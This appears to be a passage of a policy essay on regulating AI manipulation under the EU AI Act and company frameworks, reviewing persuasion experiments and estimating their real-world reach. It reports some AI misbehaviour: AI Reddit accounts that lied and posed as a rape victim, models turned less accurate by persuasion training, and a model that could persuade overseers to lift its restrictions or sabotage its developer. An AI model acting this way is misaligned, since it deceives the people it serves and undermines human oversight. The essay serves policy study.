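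If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must not proceed. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. This rule covers development and internal use as well as public release, whereas Google's misuse rules require deployment safeguards only for external release. However, the code requires the full assessment only before a model goes on the market. Until then, lighter checks at points the signatory chooses can be enough. Staff could therefore work with a very persuasive model for months before anyone studied its effect on people.

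The code sets no maximum level of risk. Two companies could test equally persuasive models, reach opposite decisions about release and both comply with it. But each company has to defend its decision to a regulator, which a purely voluntary policy would not require.

The developer does so in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. It must also contain the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test. For a persuasion experiment, officials could read these samples to see whether the model had argued, flattered or lied. The developer must normally deliver the report by the time the model goes on the market. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at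 least every six months, with a few exceptions. The public receives at most a summary of the report.

Signatories also have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, within ten days of finding that a model's involvement led to someone's death and within fifteen days for serious harm to mental or physical health. These rules suit a case in which a chatbot encourages one user's delusions better than they suit an influence campaign, where it may be impossible to show which voters changed their minds, let alone why.

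### Who signed, and what the Commission can enforce

MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act’s code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported in July that Anthropic would sign the code and that OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had already committed to doing so. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also signed. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter, which deals with manipulation. Meta refused to sign.

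A company that refuses the code is still bound by the AI Act. If Meta offers a sufficiently advanced model in the EU, it must assess and reduce systemic risks and find its own way to prove that it has done so. The Commission has accepted the code as an adequate means of proof, according to a June 2026 article on Mondaq, but Samwald and colleagues caution that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

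The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't penalise anyone for breaking them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives August 2, 2027 as the compliance deadline for models released before August 2025.

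For manipulation, the power to demand information may be the most useful. There is no agreed numerical threshold for persuasiveness, so a regulator can much more easily show that a developer never set a risk tier or ran a test than that its model is too persuasive.

### How Article 5 differs

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, also bans some manipulation. Nobody may sell or use an AI system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Article 5 separately bans systems that distort behavior in a significantly harmful way by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic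 situation.

Article 5 may well prohibit an investment chatbot that frightens pensioners into buying a worthless fund, even if the chatbot has only a few hundred customers. The code might impose no further requirement, since a few hundred customers are not a large population. Now suppose a developer trains a general model with extraordinary persuasive ability, and no one has yet used it to manipulate anybody. Article 5 gives no obvious ground for stopping its release, but the code requires the developer to assess the risk first and withhold the model if that risk is unacceptable.

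Article 5 resembles OpenAI's usage rules because both prohibit harmful uses, while the code is more like Google's threshold. The code requires only an estimate of risk, but Article 5 requires a causal link between the technique and the harm, which would be difficult to prove for a single voter in an election.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic meet the duty

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and committed to the code about three months later. It resolved the conflict by keeping two documents. When it announced the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The newer document includes manipulation and explains how the company meets specific legal duties.

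OpenAI describes manipulation in terms close to the code's, but it refers to distorting behavior and leaves out beliefs. Its examples are campaigns aimed at the public, and it does not mention high-stakes decision-makers. A model that gradually misled one official would fit the EU definition more clearly than OpenAI's.

A bigger problem is that the code requires a tier and an estimate of probability and severity, and OpenAI provides neither for manipulation. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out, but it can't do the same for manipulation until it sets a threshold.

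OpenAI could defend itself in two ways. It calls the document a publicly available summary of its EU framework, and the full version, which signatories must give the AI Office without redactions, may contain more. It could also point out that the code requires monitoring after release, but the code requires this in addition to tests and tiers. Unless the full version fills these gaps, OpenAI does not appear to be doing what it signed up to do.

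Anthropic also has two documents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as its voluntary view of best practice, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not for manipulation. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet legal requirements, covers manipulation and uses a system of tiers.

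Anthropic's compliance framework may not have covered manipulation from the start. Anthropic introduced the framework in December 2025, mainly in response to a Californian law, and the list of risks in its announcement did not include manipulation. By July 2026, the company's description of the framework included it. This suggests that Anthropic added manipulation because of the EU code, though the announcement may have been incomplete.

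Anthropic does not seem to want American law to follow the EU on this point. In June 2026, it proposed requiring frontier developers to test for four catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the risks as biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities, loss of control and AI that automates its own development.

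A critic could say that both companies leave manipulation to their lawyers as a compliance matter while their safety teams concentrate on other dangers. That worry is fair, especially about OpenAI, whose legal document is so vague about manipulation. But a duty in a legal document may also last longer. OpenAI was free to delete persuasion from its own framework in 2025. If it deleted manipulation from its EU framework, it would depart from the code and have to convince the Commission that it was meeting the Act in some other way.

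### METR's attempts to write a manipulation tier

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for developers who need to write a framework for the EU. METR offers it as an example, not a recommendation. The April 2025 version contained a manipulation tier. A model would reach this tier if it could "manipulate individuals or groups at scale" into taking harmful actions they would not otherwise take, by exploiting cognitive vulnerabilities, creating highly persuasive false beliefs or generating deeply personalised campaigns.

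METR added a note calling its own definition vague and advising developers to make it more specific. The definition improves on Google's by requiring harmful actions, so it would not count people whom a model had talked into something good. But it does not specify how many people the model must manipulate, how often it must succeed or how serious the harm must be.

By the August 2025 version, METR had given up on defining the tier. It left the definition blank and told developers to supply a measurable one. The November version also leaves it blank.

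Hacking is an example of a risk with a measurable tier. METR's August template places a model in the dangerous tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR warns that no clear formula links such scores to real harm, but two testers would probably agree on whether a model had met the threshold.

A manipulation tier could follow the same pattern. For example, a model might reach a hypothetical tier if, in conversations of up to an hour, it could persuade adults to move a quarter of their savings into an unsuitable fund at twice the rate a trained salesperson could. This definition is precise, but no developer could ethically test it with people's real savings, and a safe test with a $1 bonus would reveal much less. Whoever fills in METR's blank has to choose between a tier that is close to the harm and one that is easy to test.

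METR's suggested tests measure the harm even less directly. They are two studies of persuasive writing, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* and *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*. Written arguments and propaganda articles provide little evidence about the long, personal exchanges that the code specifically mentions.

The template is more useful on safeguards. METR suggests that developers avoid training a model to influence opinions covertly, publish the instructions that govern its behavior, and filter and monitor conversations. They could also work with the platforms that use their models, such as a social network, which might limit uses that gave one political group an unfair advantage. The November version adds monitoring for large-scale propaganda. A developer could adopt all of these safeguards without knowing how persuasive its model was, but it would still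 have no threshold for stopping a release.

METR's November template also mentions persuasion in a separate tier for models that could sabotage the company that built them. A model can reach this tier by having extreme or superhuman ability in a narrow domain "like cybersecurity or persuasion". Before using such a model internally, a developer would have to limit its permissions, monitor its reasoning automatically and require human oversight of high-stakes decisions. This is close to what people worried about human control want, because the safeguards come before the developer's staff start relying on the model. However, the template sets no numerical threshold for "extreme", and human oversight is a weaker protection than usual against a model that can persuade its overseers.

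### How the frameworks compare

| Document | Is manipulation covered? | Threshold | Consequence for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | Yes | A written level with no numbers | A safety case and approval before public release |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No | None | None |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | None; OpenAI calls its approach exploratory | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
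| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No | None | None |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Yes | A system of tiers | As a signatory of the code, Anthropic may not release a model with unacceptable risk |

Of these three companies, only Google includes manipulation in the framework it wrote for its own purposes. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also accepted the safety chapter, so they have the same duty as OpenAI and Anthropic to set a measurable tier. Meta has no such duty under the code, though under the Act the Commission could still ask how it assesses manipulation.

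Chinese developers had published much less. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight companies' frameworks with the code. It listed documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. If a Western developer had held back a persuasive model, its customers could have turned to a Chinese company that had not published a threshold for any risk.

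### Whether American state law reaches persuasion

California's SB 53, the law behind Anthropic's December announcement, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk. It defines this as the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that a model causes by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, by evading its developer's or user's control, or by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft.

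SB 53 does not list manipulation, but some manipulation could qualify as theft, which under the law includes theft by false pretences. A model that tricked 20,000 savers into handing over $60,000 each, with nobody supervising it, would cause $1.2 billion in losses. The law could apply if a court treated the whole scheme as one incident. If a criminal gang directed the same fraud, this part of the definition probably wouldn't cover it, because the model would be acting under human oversight. A model that persuaded its developer's staff to remove its restrictions might count as evading control, but only if deaths, injuries or losses on the required scale could follow.

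California's definition excludes almost all election interference, since an election can be stolen without killing anyone or destroying property. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely, so it probably has the same gap. The two laws could therefore apply to a model that commits an enormous fraud by itself, but would hardly cover the propagandists and ordinary fraudsters that Google wrote its manipulation level to address.

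## Whether laboratory persuasion carries over to ordinary life

A developer that follows the EU code has to estimate how much harm a persuasive model could do across society. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers pay people to chat with a model for a few minutes. Models are very persuasive in these experiments, but so far there is little sign that they have changed many minds in real elections.

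### AI against expert persuaders

A 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies of older language models and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between the models and people. Tadepalli points out that the results varied widely, mostly with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. The average is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

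More recent experiments have used better models and more skilled human opponents. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral subject.

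| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

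Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI, saw which of their earlier conversations had worked, and looked up what the AI would have written in their place. They improved so little that it may have been chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second. The coached debaters matched it only when the researchers limited its replies to roughly 55 words and slowed them to roughly 92 seconds. Its average effect was then the same as theirs, give or take about 1.7 points.

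The tie is still a concern because even the restricted AI was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. A fraud ring could run thousands of copies of it, far more than the number of champion debaters it could hire. However, the experiment put the humans at a disadvantage by making them type every message during the conversation instead of pasting in prepared text. They were also talking to strangers, and a friend or family doctor might be more persuasive.

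In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children, a charity for which their firm had collected donations for seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much (the paper's first version put the ratio at nearly three). Linch thinks the paper overstates this result, because decisions about fractions of a pound may not tell us much about real donations. The participants had also just received the money, and people may part with a bonus more easily than with their own savings.

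Most of the change in opinion faded. The researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new £1 donation decision about four and a half months after the first. The small effect that remained is still evidence that some of the change was sincere, because people who had only told the researchers what they wanted to hear would have had little reason to keep it up for ten months.

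### More claims, whether or not they are true

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an earlier and larger study published in *Science* by Hackenburg and colleagues, examined what makes some models more persuasive than others. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes the research, which drew on nearly 77,000 British participants and 91,000 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part, says the team tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues.

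Simon puts the average effect at around 10 points out of 100. A conversation changed people's views 41% to 52% more than a single written message, depending on the model. Larger models were more persuasive, but extra training for persuasion mattered more than size. Telling a model to fill its answers with information also made it much more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to a person's attitudes and background had little effect. This counts against the fear that AI will exploit each voter's psychological weaknesses, at least in a single conversation.

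In Scaling Laws' podcast interview *The Persuasion Machine* (2026), David Rand explains that models became less accurate when researchers trained them to be more persuasive. The newer experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people would not notice the inaccuracies and would go on believing such a model. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version made about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

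If AI's advantage over a skilled human comes from the amount it writes, that advantage should be largest where people read long replies, and a model limited to short messages would lose much of it. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a pension will probably read several paragraphs, but someone who gets an unexpected text about a tax cut probably won't.

### Voters in three countries

Political views on unfamiliar policies may be unusually easy to change, but Lin and colleagues (2025) tested models on something people care about more. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in *Nature*, describes experiments that randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates in a national election in the United States, Canada or Poland. According to Scaling Laws, voters who had favored the other side moved 3 to 10 percentage points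 towards the AI's candidate. Tadepalli says the effects were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. Simon reports that, as in the British study, the AI persuaded people mainly with relevant facts and evidence.

These results weaken the objection that models can persuade only people without strong views. They do not show that as many people would change their votes as changed their preference in the study. The participants had agreed to a conversation about politics, and the researchers measured which candidate they preferred, not how they later voted.

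### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's opinion may not change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. After a conversation that lasted seven minutes on average, participants could visit a separate website and sign a real petition for a cause such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform or animal welfare. They had to give their name and email address, and only those who completed every step counted as having signed.

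People who had discussed the petition with an AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second. So a brief conversation can lead to a real political act. Signing a petition takes very little effort, however, and the researchers warn that the effect may not extend to more demanding decisions such as getting vaccinated.

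The models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the two effects were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. In the second experiment, arguing with facts about the issue was one of the best ways to increase support for a petition but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign it. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others.

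Part of the explanation is that the AI mostly changed the opinions of people who disagreed with it, while most of the signatures it got came from people who already agreed. This matters for decisions other than signing petitions. For example, a chatbot may get a saver who has been considering a risky fund for months to open an account without giving her new reasons to invest. An experiment that measured her opinion of the fund before and after the conversation would record almost no effect.

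### Experts doing their own work

People who use a model at work are the most likely to give it their full attention without being asked. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the analysts spent about an hour on data from a fictional farming cooperative, estimating how much an advisory programme helped farms and recommending whether to expand or end it.

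The analysis in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) involved four judgement calls, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible answers. A coin flip decided which answer the agent would favor. The agent had to argue honestly, and the analysts did not know about the coin flip. They chose the agent's answer 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant no influence. When they explained their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

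The agent's effect on the final recommendation was less clear. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy if the agent favored it, but a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time even if the agent had no influence. According to KIberblick, the team registered its analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. That is a minor weakness here, because the choice of analysis could hardly account for a result of 86%.

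The trial comes much closer to ordinary life than a chat between strangers about policy, because trained analysts used a familiar kind of tool for the kind of task they do professionally. But both answers were reasonable, so an analyst lost little by going along with the agent, and some may have done so to save themselves the effort of deciding. A respected human colleague might have had a similar effect. The result is therefore strong evidence that models can determine which answer experts choose when the data leave a question open, but it provides no evidence that they can get experts to accept something plainly wrong. Safety reviewers also face plenty of open questions, such as whether an odd test result deserves another week of investigation.

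### What happens outside the laboratory

Tadepalli flatly denies that persuasion in studies translates into persuasion in the real world. His evidence includes the quiet 2026 midterms. He adds that 1.7% of the voters targeted by one campaign's chatbot replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That share is surprisingly large, even if a text exchange can last an hour with only a few messages. This campaign seems to have found it easier to keep people talking than to get them to start.

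CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns that used bots to hear from more voters and only sometimes to change their minds. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the political texting business expect AI to transform their work, while others consider texts a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve. We can learn less from a quiet first election about what AI can do if many of the campaigns were still learning how to use it.

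The best field evidence on long-term use is the eight-week experiment by Kalla, in which covert persuasion had little effect. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. The experiment reproduced much of ordinary use, such as weeks of everyday questions and exposure to other news, but the researchers paid participants $4 for each week of the treatment period in which they held at least ten conversations.

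Older research on campaigns also suggests that the setting matters as much as the message. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) found small effects in 59 experiments on political advertising, whatever the context, message, sender or audience. Yet Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments in which professional canvassers durably changed attitudes through long conversations at people's homes. People can evidently be persuaded in ordinary life, but advertisers, unlike canvassers, don't get to have long conversations with them.

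One experiment points strongly the other way. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum behind one of OpenAI's persuasion tests. Linch reports that the accounts, which used GPT-4o, did better at changing minds than about 98% of the forum's users. In OpenAI's test, the model had reached about the 78th percentile. The accounts lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. Laboratory tests may therefore underestimate what a model can do when nobody makes it behave ethically. The forum's members were real and unpaid, but unlike most people scrolling through social media, they had come to hear counterarguments.

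Conversations with chatbots can show signs of influence that polls and election results would not reveal. Anthropic has studied how Claude influences people in normal use. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports that an analysis of 1.5 million conversations found signs that the user's picture of reality was becoming distorted in about 1 in 1,300, and signs of distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. At an assumed 100 million conversations a day, 1 in 6,000 would be almost 17,000 a day. These signs come from transcripts, and nobody followed the users to see what they did.

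### Why the effects might be small, or merely hard to see

The obvious explanation is the scarcity of attention that Simon describes. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in *Science*, mentions that only 73 of 8,000 people (less than 1%) were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

The effect also fades with time. Participants in the follow-up survey had kept only about a seventh of their original change of opinion. Repeated conversations might sustain or even strengthen the effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that to future research. Most experiments also present only one side, whereas during an election people hear from the other side too, which could use the same models.

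Distrust of AI is a weaker explanation than it seems. In *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many assumed an AI's position was fixed and saw little point in trying to change it. People may defend a political loyalty more strongly than an exercise routine, but Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

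Lack of attention, fading effects and competing messages would all make AI persuasion less powerful than experiments suggest, and they could persist for years. Slow adoption protects people only until campaigns and criminals learn to use the tools. Poor measurement can hide real effects, since polls that miss the result by four points, as they did in key midterm races, cannot detect a one-point effect of AI. Tadepalli doubts that the hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China changed anyone's mind. He may be right, but people rarely say that a stranger's post has persuaded them. The absence of visible effects makes enormous effects unlikely but does little to rule out small ones.

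### From one conversation to a whole population

The average change in a population is roughly the effect of one full conversation multiplied by the share of people the AI reaches, the share of those people who keep talking, and the share of the effect that lasts.

In a state with 5 million voters, a campaign could promote a policy by sending unsolicited texts, while a popular chatbot could promote the same policy to its ordinary users.

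| Factor | Campaign texts | Everyday chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one conversation | 12.9 points (measured in paid volunteers) | 12.9 points (measured in paid volunteers) |
| Share of people reached | About 1%: 60% get a text (assumed) and 1.7% of those reply (one campaign's figure) | 40% use the chatbot (assumed) |
| Share who keep talking about the policy | 50% (assumed) | 25% (assumed) |
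| Share of the effect that lasts for months | 14% (measured in paid volunteers) | 14% (measured in paid volunteers) |
| Average change across all voters | 0.009 points | 0.18 points |

The campaign texts 3 million people, of whom 51,000 reply and 25,500 have a real conversation. Averaged over the whole state, opinion shifts by about 0.07 points at first and by less than 0.01 points several months later. On the generous assumption that a one-point shift changes one vote for every hundred people who had the conversation, the campaign gains about 3,300 votes if everyone votes straight away and about 460 if they vote months later. Florida's 2000 presidential election was decided by 537 votes, so this could occasionally matter, but in most races it would make no difference.

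The chatbot is no better at arguing than the texts, but it has twenty times the effect because people already use it. Even the estimated lasting change of 0.18 points may be too high. If covert persuasion is only a tenth as effective as open persuasion, as Kalla found, the change drops to about 0.02 points.

On a 100-point scale, a conversation that already moves people by 13 points can become at most about eight times more effective, but the share of voters reached in the calculation could grow a hundredfold, from 1% to 100%. A company that puts a chatbot on every phone may therefore increase the political influence of AI more than one that trains a more persuasive model. Tappin, one of the researchers in the expert study, makes a similar argument about online persuasion generally in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More than Persuasiveness*.

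The calculation's main weakness is that it treats the factors as independent. People who keep talking to a campaign's bot may already support the candidate, leaving little opinion to change, though they might become more likely to vote. They may also be lonelier or more trusting than paid volunteers, and easier to sway.

An average is also the wrong measure for fraud. Suppose criminals text 10 million savers and 1.7%, or 170,000 people, reply. If 1% of those send $10,000 each (both figures assumed), 1,700 people lose a total of $17 million, even though the average saver's opinion of the fund has hardly changed. Low reply rates are much more reassuring about elections than about fraud, because a criminal needs only a few people to say yes.

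### A field study that could settle the question

It is not known how much a model persuades people who are not paid to listen. A large campaign that already plans to use AI texts could measure this by randomising twice. It would first choose at random which voters to text, which would show how many people it can reach. It would then randomly assign each voter who replied to either an AI that argues for the candidate or one that only answers practical questions, such as where to vote. The second comparison matters more because both groups consist of people who chose to reply.

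The study would need about 160,000 people in each group to detect a difference of half a percentage point in turnout, assuming the usual statistical standards and that roughly half of them vote. The 51,000 people who replied in the example would be enough to detect a difference of about 1.3 points. Public records show who voted but not for whom, so a separate polling organisation would have to ask about opinions and vote choice, ideally after a few days, a month and six months. It should contact everyone in both groups, including those who stopped replying after one message.

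The researchers could also offer a random subset of voters payment to have the same conversation. If paid voters moved by 13 points and unpaid voters by 2, laboratory results would greatly exaggerate what a model can do in ordinary life. If both moved by 13, a model would need only access to people to match the laboratory result, and popular chatbots already have that access. To keep the study ethical, the bot should say that it is an AI and make only accurate claims, so the study could not show how persuasive a dishonest model would be.

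A savings app could run a similar study with customers who had agreed to take part in research. Its chatbot would favor one of two equally suitable funds, chosen at random for each customer, and the app would record where customers put their savings over the next year. Anthropic's trial also used random assignment, but it involved a fictional cooperative, while these customers would be investing their own money. Because the funds are equally suitable, the researchers could measure the chatbot's influence without steering anyone into a bad investment.

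## Whether a developer can detect the threshold before release

A field study needs a model that people can already use, so a developer deciding whether to release a new model can rely only on laboratory tests. These tests can show whether the model changes minds more than a leaflet does and, with enough participants, whether it does so more than the previous model. They can't yet show whether it has reached a threshold like Google's, because nobody has worked out how large an effect in the laboratory corresponds to severe harm outside it.

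### Nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

In the broadest test so far, Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people through crowd-working platforms and ran nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, covering three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries (the UK, the US and India). Google DeepMind (2026) says these evaluations are the foundation of its testing for harmful manipulation.

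All nine followed the same steps. Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About two thirds then had at least five exchanges with the model, which secretly promoted one side, while the rest read cards that favored the same side. Afterwards everyone gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it. At the end, the researchers explained what they had made up and quizzed participants to check that they had understood.

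The researchers gave the model one of two sets of instructions. The first included a hidden goal and a list of manipulative tactics to use, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The second included the same kind of hidden goal but prohibited deceiving anyone or inventing information.

The finance experiment involved a stable fund and a risky fund. In the policy experiment, participants considered a national proposal, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment to every farming household. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus, $3 in the American version, to a campaign group. In the health experiment, they chose between two supplements. For example, one sleeping tablet worked within 20 minutes but left some users groggy the next morning, while the other was slower and had few side effects. Participants could ask to consult a health adviser, or give up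 part of their bonus for a trial pack. They didn't know that the campaign groups and supplements were fictional, so they believed acting on their opinion would cost them money.

The researchers used four measures. The first, "strengthened belief", counted people who already leaned towards the model's side and moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale. The second, "flipped belief", counted people who leaned the other way and crossed the midpoint. The third was a commitment that cost nothing, such as signing the petition or asking for an adviser, and the fourth was a commitment of money.

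### How to read an odds ratio

Suppose 200 people prefer a stable fund. Then 100 of them talk to a model that promotes a risky fund, and the other 100 read cards that promote it. These numbers are invented.

| | Switched to the risky fund | Stayed with the stable fund | Odds of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to the model | 60 | 40 | 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 |
| Read the cards | 30 | 70 | 30 ÷ 70 = 0.43 |

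The odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 0.43, or 3.5. People who talked to the model were twice as likely to switch, since 60 is twice 30, but readers can easily take the odds ratio to mean they were 3.5 times as likely. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities only when the outcome is rare.

The result is also uncertain, because another 200 people would have behaved a little differently. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true value about 95 times in 100 if the experiment were repeated and the range recalculated each time. Here it runs from about 1.9 to 6.3. With the same percentages but only ten people in each group, it would run from about 0.5 to 22, which would be consistent with a model less persuasive than the cards or one far more persuasive.

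### Large effects in finance, small ones in health

The table gives the odds ratios that Akbulut and colleagues found, with the three countries combined. The first figure in each cell is for the model told to manipulate, and the second is for the model given only a hidden goal. An asterisk means that the 95% confidence interval excludes 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

| Measure | Public policy | Finance | Health |
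|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46* and 1.39* | 4.76* and 3.53* | 1.04 and 0.73* |
| Flipped belief | 2.10* and 1.83* | 3.44* and 3.05* | 1.42* and 0.79 |
| Commitment without money | 1.34* and 1.25* | 1.20 and 1.16 | 1.07 and 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 and 1.25 | 1.52* and 1.38* | 1.16 and 1.02 |

The model changed beliefs about investments much more than it changed what people did with their money. Of those who talked to the manipulative version, 62% staked some of their bonus, compared with 52% of the card readers. The model had little effect on behavior in the health experiment, and when it wasn't instructed to manipulate, it strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Participants found the health chatbot less knowledgeable and more repetitive than the others. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health topics may have made it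 stick closely to its script. If so, the low health figures partly reflect a safeguard, and a fraudster using a model without that training might be more persuasive.

The odds ratios also depend heavily on how well the cards worked. Finance has by far the highest ratio for strengthened belief because the cards rarely worked there, strengthening only 17% of beliefs, compared with 58% in health. The manipulative model strengthened beliefs less often in finance (49%) than in public policy (56%) or health (59%). The health cards took the form of reviews by other users, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

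This is a serious problem for thresholds written as odds ratios, because a developer could bring a model below the threshold by writing better cards, without changing the model. Publishing the raw percentages, as Akbulut and colleagues do, makes this much easier to spot.

### Differences between countries

Participants in India behaved differently from British and American participants in 22 of 24 statistical comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, they were more likely to sign, ask for advice or give money, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. British and American participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12 comparisons. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their beliefs about a policy and to donate.

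These comparisons combine people who talked to the model with people who read cards, so they show that Indian participants were more ready to act after either one, but not whether the model had a bigger effect on them. Answering that would require a separate odds ratio for each country. Until someone calculates those, a developer can't safely assume that a model that passes a test on British volunteers would also pass one in India.

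### Manipulating more often did not reliably work better

A developer would save a lot of time if it could count manipulative tactics instead of recruiting thousands of people. Akbulut and colleagues checked whether this would work in the policy experiment. The instructions to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies containing a tactic, but did not detectably change any of the four outcomes. In finance, however, the instructions strengthened beliefs more often, and in health they improved both belief measures.

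People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it raised doubts about the people and institutions around them or spoke badly of another group. No tactic was significantly linked to signing or giving money. These correlations don't show that appealing to fear backfires, because the model may have tried it when it was already failing to persuade.

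The count is also unreliable. A language model counted the uses of eight tactics. It was about 95% accurate on clear examples, but on a set of difficult ones it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. Such errors would tend to hide a real link between manipulation and success. The study therefore gives developers a good reason not to rely on counting tactics, but it doesn't prove that the tactics are harmless or ineffective.

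### From a measured effect to severe harm

Google's manipulation level requires additional expected harm at severe scale, which an odds ratio doesn't measure. Suppose a fraud ring asks a million savers to put $10,000 each into a worthless fund, and a chatbot multiplies each saver's odds of investing by 1.52, the odds ratio for staking the bonus. If 52% would have invested without the chatbot, as in the experiment, it adds about 100,000 victims and $1 billion in losses. If only one in a thousand would have, it adds about 500 victims and $5 million. The harm differs by a factor of about 200, even though the odds ratio is the same.

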